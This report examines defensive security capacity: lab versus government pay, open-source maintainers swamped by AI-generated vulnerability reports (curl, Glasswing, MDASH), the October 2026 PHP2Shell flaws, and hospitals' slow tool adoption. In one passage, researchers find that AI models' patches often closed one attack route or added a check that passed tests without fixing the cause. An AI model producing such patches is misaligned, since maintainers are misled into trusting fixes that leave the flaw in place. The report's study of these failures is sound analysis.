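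Anthropic's share sale is an unplanned test of whether lab pay keeps people from working on defensive projects. Once they can sell, thousands of employees will have enough money to work on whatever they like. If pay was holding some of them back, a number should leave over the next couple of years to start or fund such projects. If hardly any do, they may already have thought the lab was the best place to do the work, or defence may never have been their main interest.

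### Attempts to compete

Special pay scales are the most direct remedy. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical allowance" of £25,150 to £70,395 to ordinary civil-service pay, which raises it by roughly 60 to 100 per cent. Its top salary of £145,000 is still well below the bottom of Anthropic's range for a research engineer. That may be enough for people who care about the work and can accept a bearable pay cut, but there seem to be no public figures on how long they stay. The scale also creates a smaller version of the same problem among government-backed employers. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a post in a government-backed AI security programme at no more than £51,465, while the best-paid jobs at the AI Security Institute, in the same city, pay nearly three times as much.

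Fellowships help people enter the field. Anthropic says more than 80 per cent of its earlier fellows produced papers, and the mentors include security researchers. Papers are not defensive tools, though, and a lab's own programme may also help it recruit. Secondments, in which people work temporarily for another organisation, avoid the pay gap if the home employer keeps paying their salary. The AI Security Institute accepts secondees, but there seems to be no published evidence on what they achieve. Other funders pay for an engineer to work within an existing software project, as at the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language that many websites use.

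CISA is trying to rebuild by hiring. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that the acting director planned to recruit 329 people, and that by September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire about 250. Those hires would replace roughly a quarter of the people who left. *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (Axios, 2026) reports that a House spending bill included $20 million for critical vacancies, which would pay about 16 people for a year at Anthropic's average compensation.

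The head of the federal personnel office, Scott Kupor, conceded in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the government probably needed to hire back some of the skills it had lost. Kupor wants to present government work as a launchpad for graduates and others early in their careers. That could bring in people whom labs would not yet hire, but the government would also lose many of them just as they became useful. Meanwhile, the administration's 2027 budget proposes eliminating another 766 to 900 CISA jobs (counts differ). An applicant choosing between CISA and a lab can't be sure the CISA job will still exist in a year, and a higher salary would only partly make up for that.

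## Why do AI-found flaws wait so long for a fix?

The flaws that defensive AI tools find in open-source code go to the code's maintainers, whether a lab, an agency or a university built the tool. AI has made flaws far easier to find but not much easier to assess. Reports therefore pile up with the few people who know each program well, and many more findings go unreported because nobody has had time to check them.

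### What a maintainer does with a report

curl is a program and code library that moves data across the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures about the security reports it receives. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, followed a report from arrival to publication. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.)

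A researcher reports a suspected flaw in curl privately, and one of the seven people on its security team usually answers within an hour. Several of them then check the claim by questioning the researcher and running any code that came with the report, which can take anywhere from hours to several days. They reject most reports. Some others describe an ordinary bug that makes curl misbehave without helping an attacker, and the team moves those to the public bug list. For the small fraction that are vulnerabilities, the team agrees a severity with the researcher (low, medium, high or critical), writes and tests a patch, and usually publishes the details when the next version comes out.

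Judging a flaw's severity takes knowledge of how people use the software. In October 2026 the curl team fixed a flaw that let a malicious server make curl use memory it had already released, and possibly run the attacker's code. The team rated it high rather than critical, judging that an attempt would most likely just crash the program. As Stenberg explained in the *Tag Archives* of his blog, daniel.haxx.se, the victim had to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server. The attacker also had to know the victim's type of processor and how curl had arranged its memory, which differs between versions of Linux.

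AI has greatly reduced the researcher's work, but the maintainer's work has changed much less. A model can find the suspicious code, write the report and build the demonstration, which Stenberg says used to be complicated and now takes a prompt or two. Models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg adds that human researchers are too. The models' reports also run to hundreds of lines. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) put the time needed to assess each report at hours to days. Better reports take longer, presumably because maintainers can no longer dismiss them at a glance. Once they have confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

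According to Contrast Security, which sells application security tools, an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing the findings came to $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, before anyone had fixed anything.

Curl's flaws are mostly minor and typically get quick fixes. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six severe and complicated vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and help the models got. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. The success rate was low. The models often closed one route of attack and left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers,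 who work for the password-software company 1Password, picked hard cases, and newer models may do better. But maintainers still have to check whether each patch they receive is correct.

### Project Glasswing, from candidate to patch

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general model, so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the model found 23,019 candidate flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were serious. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers,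 who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. The project was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw is made public. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic can miss the patch. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

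*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives the May totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) has the later totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
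| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over five months, Anthropic sent about 21 new reports a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws without a patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, even though the share with a patch doubled.

Most candidate flaws are still waiting to be checked or reported. By November, outside firms had examined 6,376 of them, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request. About 28,000 had gone to neither the firms nor a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but only 1,862 checked reports had reached a maintainer. Somebody had already reported some of the remaining confirmed flaws, but Anthropic says many others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

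Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to projects that sign up, without a human checking them first. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports, so it suits the most overloaded maintainers least.

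### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings several times. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 findings marked as fixed in September, or 0.8 per cent of the 26,153 that Anthropic had announced by then. Another 18 flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

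The 0.8 per cent figure understates how often maintainers fix reported flaws, because it includes flaws nobody had told them about. By Garrity's counts, about 2,300 findings had reached maintainers, and the 202 fixed are about 9 per cent of those. The age of the reports also matters, because the number of reports had risen to 5,087 by 2 November and more than half were probably less than ten weeks old.

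Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's totals did not match. In September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. By November the figures were 629 and 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the gap to different measures. The dashboard total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the ledger total includes only entries with the status "fixed". Ledger entries stay mostly blank until the disclosure deadline passes, which may be why so many patched flaws lack that status.

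The number of fixes depends on how they are counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes. By the dashboard's measure, maintainers had patched 208 more flaws, which is still less than 2% of the number of findings added.

Garrity's point about duplicates had better support. The ledger contained two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that many findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its other findings, and that the company stopped counting them. Presumably some maintainers had read about the same flaw twice. The firms' 94.2 per cent "true positive" rate in November also includes real flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

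The most useful part of the critique is the disagreement over severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic replies that projects have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see. The outside firms agreed with Claude much more closely, giving the same rating for 88 per cent of 1,868 findings on Anthropic's dashboard. But that table covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting the flaws that look most serious, so the table probably leaves out many cases where a firm lowered Claude's rating. The maintainers' opinion matters most for the queue, because they decide what to fix first.

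Anthropic sells its models and a code-scanning product, and a long list of serious flaws helps advertise both. Garrity's September post ends with a pitch for VulnCheck's service, which helps customers decide which vulnerabilities deserve attention. Even so, the two companies hardly dispute the raw counts, but they disagree about which ratio to calculate from them.

### Companies that fix their own code

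Anthropic's May update also reports that customers of that code-scanning product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the product launched, using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. The maintainers Anthropic contacted had patched 97 in more than twice that time.

Anthropic's explanation is that companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. If a bank scans its own payment program, the engineer who gets the finding can ask the colleague who wrote the code, change it without consulting anyone outside and install the new version on the only servers that run it. The maintainer of a shared compression library hears about the flaw from a stranger, has to keep it secret until the release and needs a fix that works in thousands of other people's programs.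 The maintainer also has less to gain from the repair than the bank does.

The comparison is limited because Anthropic did not report how many flaws its customers' scans had found or how serious they were. The 2,100 could be a large or small share of the total.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its open-source browser, Firefox, while testing Mythos Preview, so open-source code does not by itself delay fixes. Mozilla ran the search itself and pays engineers to work on Firefox.

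### curl's two floods

In 2025 curl's problem was reports of flaws that did not exist. A slide by curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg describes an AI-written report in which the faulty function, the crash and the contents of the memory registers were all invented. In *Death by a thousand slops*, on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg complained of eight such reports in a week and said some of his fellow maintainers might have only three hours a week for curl.

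The project had been paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit reports they weren't sure of. On 1 February 2026 it ended the rewards and left HackerOne, the website that handled its reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), it returned a month later because email and GitHub, which hosts its code, had worked less well, but it did not bring back the rewards.

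By spring the false reports had practically disappeared. Ending the rewards may have helped, but the models were improving at the same time, and curl's figures cannot separate the two causes. The good reports that replaced them were harder to deal with. In 2025 the team received three or four reports a week. For a stretch in October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week* (2026). At two hours each, near the bottom of the range on the slides, 70 reports a week would fill three and a half full-time jobs. A colleague with three hours a week would finish one report, perhaps two.

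People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything AI wrote. He answers that the flaws are real, and that some of the maintainers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure versions. The team can't dismiss all minor vulnerabilities either, because if it refuses one a CVE entry, the researcher can appeal and somebody else will issue it.

Finished fixes can also be held up waiting for a release. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the team would release a version a few weeks early because of the memory flaw described above. That release also included twenty-one less serious fixes, which would otherwise have waited for the original date.

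Since 26 October curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, a small retreat from coordinated disclosure that the team made because it had too little time. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described all the key maintainers as "strained, overloaded". More than 90 per cent of recent reports fell below high severity, so the change covers most of the work. Stenberg admits that each report will take as much effort as before and that attackers get a slightly longer window, but hopes that volunteers will share the work.

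The largest single batch of reports then came on 5 November, when OSS Scanner, which a curl maintainer had signed the project up for, sent one automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently raised its bar for "low", which somewhat lowers the count of vulnerabilities.

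Even so, 41 of the 45 reports described some kind of real problem. Many came with a proposed patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg is now wondering whether to stay in the programme, but OSS Scanner also found the October memory flaw, one of the worst in curl for years, so leaving would have a drawback too.

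### Ninety-nine checked reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried doing more of the work before contacting maintainers. Their pilot, codenamed MDASH, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific fix.

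By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56 per cent), according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), compared with 12 per cent for Glasswing's reports. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had appeared in a released version, so the other 41 still protected hardly anyone.

The checking seems manageable. The team spent about two days on each project, or 12 days for all 99 reports. That is about an hour per report if one person did the work, or closer to seven hours if all seven researchers worked those days. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just reading and understanding an ordinary security report had taken 30 minutes to an hour.

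The 56 per cent figure probably overstates how well the method works. All six projects came from the list that GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund supports, so they may be better organised than most, and none was sent the same flaws unchecked for comparison. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model alongside the results. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service, reports that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings in 15 projects, and that the service confirmed each one before reporting it. Like Microsoft's, this figure comes from a seller, but in both cases maintainers fixed far more when they got fewer reports and somebody had checked them first.

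### What maintainers lack

The overload reaches well beyond curl. In *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, which asked about proposed code changes instead of flaw reports. Maintainers estimated that about one in four changes was low quality or AI-generated, rising to nearly a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those large projects, burnout had overtaken code quality as the main worry. The question did not separate low-quality changes from AI-written ones, although curl has found that AI-written reports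 can be good and still exhausting. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet submissions, but this has not removed the load.

AI-found flaws wait mainly because the people who know a program well enough to judge a report about it have too little time. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the MDASH pilot, said that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited hours. Stenberg would attribute more of the delay to assessing reports than to fixing flaws, but the same few people do both.

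Having a trusted outsider check reports looks like the best way to save those hours, because the outsider can do much of the checking before the maintainer opens the report. Ready-made fixes help when the flaw is simple, but they are worth less without that checking, because a maintainer who doesn't trust a patch still has to understand the flaw. The OSS Scanner patches rarely spared curl's team that work. The pilot supplied checking and fixes together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

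The effect of money is harder to assess because none of these episodes changed funding alone. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports the view of six experts, including Josiah Dykstra, that many projects lack reliable income to cope with the extra review. Income is also very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. More money would shorten the queue if it let someone work thirty hours a week instead of three, or paid a person whom maintainers trust to check reports first. But the effect depends on what the money pays for. curl paid rewards for reports, and it received many in 2025.

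## What did the PHP flaws of October 2026 show?

Most of the flaws in curl's queue were minor, but on 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language for building websites, released fixes for two serious flaws in PHP. Under the right conditions, either one let an attacker who had not logged in run code on somebody else's web server, which is called remote code execution (RCE). Security firms nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell.

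By the usual estimate, PHP runs about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language can be identified, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Black October*. The estimate counts every site equally, so Wikipedia has the same weight as a bakery's page of opening hours.

### 2024: a problem without an agreed repair

In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months on PHP's first outside security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, paid for it. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, the budget didn't cover all of PHP's source code, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical components. They reported 27 issues, including 17 that affected security. Three of those 17 were of high severity.

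The evidence doesn't show that the 2026 flaws were in code the auditors had no money to read. The Foundation didn't name the components the auditors chose in its announcement. The flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses, so an audit of critical components could well have covered them.

The audit led indirectly to the first signs of one of the flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the fullest account. A developer on contract to the Foundation, the nonprofit that supports PHP, noticed signs of a memory problem while fixing an issue from Quarkslab's list. Somebody suggested how an attacker might use it in theory, but nobody found a practical way, and other issues with clear consequences came first.

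The 2024 bugs went unfixed partly because the security team struggled to choose a repair for the memory problem. It drafted several solutions, but each had a drawback, as Constantin (2026) describes in *A structural failure*. One would have broken existing programs, another would have opened a new way to knock sites offline, and a third required changes to thousands of extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stopped and restarted for months. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives another reason, which is that nobody could exploit the bugs.

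The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. It asked companies for money in the same post, which gave it a reason to stress the lack of resources. Its account is more believable because it also admitted the problem with decision-making, which didn't help its appeal for money.

The developers already knew about this flaw, so a bigger audit budget would probably have done little about it. More engineers might have helped, but the security team runs separately from the Foundation, and donors can fund an engineer's time more easily than they can get volunteers to agree. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

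### August 2026: AI shows that the problem is dangerous

The security firm Calif began a new audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that attackers could exploit the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The cloud-security company Wiz found another way to exploit it later in August, and OpenAI found others in September.

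For this flaw, AI contributed mainly to the second step of software defence, confirming that a flaw is serious, because a person had already seen signs of it two years earlier. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Wiz's researchers, who wrote that demonstrating an attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that the newest AI models made it much easier. Wiz and OpenAI both gain from a dramatic account of what AI can do, but this account is consistent with the experience of PHP's own developers, who looked for a practical attack in 2024 and found none.

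The proof immediately led everyone the Foundation paid for security work to put this problem first. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends. The team had failed for months to choose a repair, but it then had one ready in about ten weeks.

Two groups reported the same flaw on the same day, which also suggests that an attacker with a comparable model could have found it. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups were examining PHP at the time, possibly under the same programme.

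### 20 and 21 October: a private warning that mostly held

PHP's maintainers and the companies helping them used those weeks to warn the biggest web hosts privately. Whittaker says they wanted the companies that run the most servers to have the fixes before the public release. A host that manages 100,000 customers' sites can update them all, so warning a few dozen companies can protect far more sites than a public appeal to each owner. Attackers who study the published patch also can't use the flaws against sites that already have the fix.

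The maintainers had planned to publish on 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score. Around 20:00, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working and then deleted it, but copies had already spread. The security firm watchTowr also publicly confirmed that the flaws were real (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. They didn't publish immediately because Linux distributors were still preparing their packages, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

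Another dispute concerned Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages with security fixes included. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reports the Foundation's complaint that Chainguard shipped fixes before the embargo ended. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. Whoever is right, suppliers have an incentive to ship early because it protects their own customers, even though it gives attackers a repaired copy to study before everyone else has the patch.

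Governments and companies, including Nintendo, took hundreds of sites offline, some before the patch was out, as Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, added rules to block the attacks and later counted millions of attempts.

The wave of mass hacking that Whittaker and others had expected did not follow, at least at first. Early in the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of breaches and thought none of the public attack programs worked.

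Whittaker credits the private warning, and it very likely helped. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, Cloudflare was blocking attacks, and many owners had switched their sites off. Comparing break-ins at warned hosts with break-ins at similar unwarned hosts would help separate these causes, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Attackers may also have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said it had no evidence that hackers had managed to exploit the flaws before they became public. Both can be true, since an attempt can fail. Whittaker suggests that the attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. If they stole the details, too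 many people knew, and it would be safer to send the next private warning to fewer people. If they found the flaws themselves, ten weeks was too long to wait.

### Sites with no patch to install

The release covered PHP 8.2 and newer, but the flaws affect every version since 5.4, which came out in 2012. The PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify told Greig that roughly half of all PHP sites run those older versions. If that and the 70 per cent estimate are both right, about a third of websites had no official patch to install.

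Jardim said the job was "an afternoon of updates" for someone who knows where all their PHP is running. A site on an unsupported version has to move to a newer version of the language, which can break programs written for the old one. For example, if a contractor built a bakery's website in 2017 and is long gone, the order form may stop working after the move, and the owner may never have heard of PHP. Jardim thinks sites that nobody has updated in years usually have nobody watching them either.

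Some operators who were paying attention also struggled. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how they spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had installed. PHP also runs inside routers and storage devices, which Sanabria considered low risk unless strangers could reach them over a network.

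A faster flaw finder or patch writer would do little for the bakery. The owner would benefit more from a tool that moved old PHP programs to a supported version and tested that the order form still worked. Such a tool would also be narrow and defensive, but harder to sell to someone who doesn't know they need it.

Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks patching by counting services that its scanners first saw on a vulnerable version and later on a fixed one. It can't easily show how many sites are safe, because some Linux distributors repair a flaw without changing the version number, which can make a repaired server look vulnerable. OffSeq, a site that collects threat reports, lists emergency patches for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. These presumably came from other suppliers, because Censys confirms that the old versions get no official fix. Whittaker, at the end of October, and OffSeq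 both put the number of sites or servers still unprotected in the millions.

Owners who updated in October had to update again in November, when PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Successful attacks may also have become more common after the early calm. By 19 November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) had described the original flaws as "widely exploited", and OffSeq mentions break-ins on Palo Alto Networks devices. Neither is strong evidence. Writers may have stopped distinguishing attempts from break-ins, and there seems to be no public count of successful attacks.

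### One full-time employee

According to Barron in Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026), the Foundation had 14 contractors, most of them part-time, and Barron was its only full-time employee. Board members work unpaid. The project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of contributors had not doubled. According to Daubois (2026) in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, the security team had closed 106 reports since July that were duplicates, weren't vulnerabilities or couldn't be reproduced, compared with 15 vulnerabilities it published.

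In May 2026 the PHP Foundation announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to pay one security engineer, Volker Dusch, for six months. In the first month Dusch scanned more than 300 popular PHP packages, and maintainers published nearly a hundred fixes. But Dusch wrote in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* that there had been little time to help with PHP itself.

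The same grant later paid for a second person, Daniel Scherzer, on a short-term basis. Scherzer published the fixes at 6:30 a.m. on release day after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). If the six months began in May, they ended in November, the month of the seven new critical flaws. The Foundation had said it wanted the team to continue after the grant ended.

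The public-goods theory doesn't fully explain why PHP is so short of money. A large user should pay for shared code when its own savings exceed the cost, and PHP has plenty of large users. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) names Facebook, Wikipedia and Etsy among the sites that use PHP or began on it. Some of them could surely justify paying a few engineers, but perhaps each expects another to do it. Before August they also couldn't have known what fixing the memory problem was worth, because PHP's maintainers didn't know either.

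Quintin, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the episode "the perfect example" of why companies should give open source more money and people. The episode is good evidence that widely shared code can be maintained with very few resources. It is weaker evidence that money alone would have sped up the repair, because people disagreed over which fix to choose and few developers know PHP's engine well. It also doesn't show how often thin funding leads to such delays, since equally underfunded projects that have had no emergency don't make the news.

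There seems to be no public total for what companies have given since October. In late October, Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page listed about 800 backers in the tier that starts at $5 a month and about 70 supporters in the tier that starts at $100. If all of them still gave the minimum, those two tiers would bring in about $11,000 a month, not counting larger sponsors and grants. In November, PHP Architect was still appealing for donations in an episode of another of its podcasts, *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*. According to the episode's description, the Foundation's funding "had PHP ready" for the emergency. That seems fair for the ten weeks after 11 August, when the Foundation could pay several people to work on nothing else, but not for the two years before.

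## Why are hospitals and utilities slow to adopt security tools?

A hospital or water plant may have neglected software, just as a small business may, but it can't go offline for a week to fix it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that run a lot of old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They argue that AI will help attackers before it helps these organisations.

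### Why AI may help their attackers first

Many organisations are easy to break into, yet most have escaped a serious attack. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Murphy and Stone think many such businesses escaped because skilled attackers were scarce and chose better targets.

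An attacker who wants money will go ahead only if

p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain and C is the cost of the attack, including the risk of prison. Suppose (the figures are invented) a clinic would pay a $50,000 ransom and one attempt in five succeeds, so that an attempt is worth $10,000. If it takes a skilled person three weeks, at a cost of $15,000, the attacker leaves the clinic alone. If an AI system does most of the work and the cost falls to $2,000, the clinic is worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed. Murphy and Stone expect the risk of arrest to fall too, because investigators often recognise a gang by the tools it reuses, and AI can write new ones for each attack.

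AI also gives organisations less time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to take skill and patience. One person using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, built working attacks on several serious published flaws within hours. If attackers can work that fast, an organisation that takes two months to install a patch would be exposed for nearly all of that time.

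Murphy and Stone expect defensive AI tools that write and review code to spread easily, because most software uses one of a few programming languages. Even a badly run organisation benefits when its suppliers use these tools. A tool that lists an organisation's machines or monitors its network is harder to spread, because somebody has to fit it to that organisation's mix of equipment. The organisations with the fewest people to do this will probably benefit last.

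The breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows how much security depends on the people responsible for it. In March 2017 the makers of Struts, an open-source package for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff patched most of their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and copied the records of about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed 76 days later. An AI tool that listed every machine would probably have found the forgotten application. But an audit had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching years earlier, and Equifax hadn't finished the work, so its managers might have been just as slow to install the AI tool.

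The forecast is based mainly on incentives, and the evidence since 2025 is mixed. The PHP flaws did not immediately lead to a wave of mass hacking. But the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports that month of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven US states. It isn't clear whether those attackers used AI.

An organisation might still argue that a rare attack costs less than years of good security. Murphy and Stone answer that organisations that wait will all try to hire the same few experts after a wave of attacks, and that replacing old systems can take years even with money and staff. They add that much of the harm falls on outsiders.

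A hospital deciding whether to buy a detector has no financial reason to count the patients an attack would harm at other hospitals. In 2021 ransomware, which locks up an organisation's files until it pays, crippled four hospitals in San Diego. Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully of the University of California San Diego studied the effects on nearby hospitals. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the median time in the waiting room there rose by 48 per cent, the number of patients who left without seeing anyone rose by 128 per cent, and visits in which patients left against medical advice rose by 50 per cent. A later study by Dameff and Tully found that people in cardiac arrest fared worse at hospitals near an attacked one.

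### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a 100-bed hospital wants an AI tool that monitors the traffic of its medical devices and recommends patches. (The hospital and all its figures are invented.)

The first step is budget approval. The licence costs $60,000 a year, and the finance committee has to weigh it against a nurse's salary or repairs to a leaking roof. Dameff says rural hospitals "lose a ton of money" and depend on their communities to rescue them. If the request misses the annual budget round, it may have to wait for the next one.

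Then the hospital's security staff review the vendor. The tool will have access to the whole network and perhaps patient records, so a careless vendor could give attackers a way in. When ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a vendor that processed about half of all medical claims in the United States, many hospitals and clinics could not collect payments, and some had to reduce services.

Lawyers on both sides then negotiate contract terms, including who may see patient data, how soon the vendor must report a break-in, and who pays if the tool disrupts a ward.

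An engineer then integrates the tool by connecting it to the network equipment, matching the addresses it detects to actual devices, and deciding who will receive its alarms at night. The hospital may have an infusion pump from one maker, a heart monitor from another and a scanner with a missing manual, so the engineer can't copy another hospital's settings. Geller (2026) reports in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools* that healthcare security teams are already too stretched to monitor all the technology their employers are adopting.

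Last, the team tests the tool alongside clinical systems. Some old devices freeze when they receive unexpected network traffic, so the team tries the tool on spare equipment, then on one ward overnight, and then across the hospital.

If these steps take four, two, three, three and two months, the hospital gets its tool after 14 months. A charity that paid for the licence might save the four months of budgeting, but the other ten would remain. The hospital would also still have to pay for an engineer to spend half the week on the tool, which at $70,000 a year costs more than the licence. If a group of hospitals reviewed the vendor together and signed one contract, those two steps might take one month instead of five, which would save as much time as the free licence.

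### Why a hospital can't simply patch a pump

A security tool may recommend patches that a hospital can't install. Good vendors patch consumer products in days or weeks, but health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, according to *UPGRADE*, a programme page from ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research.

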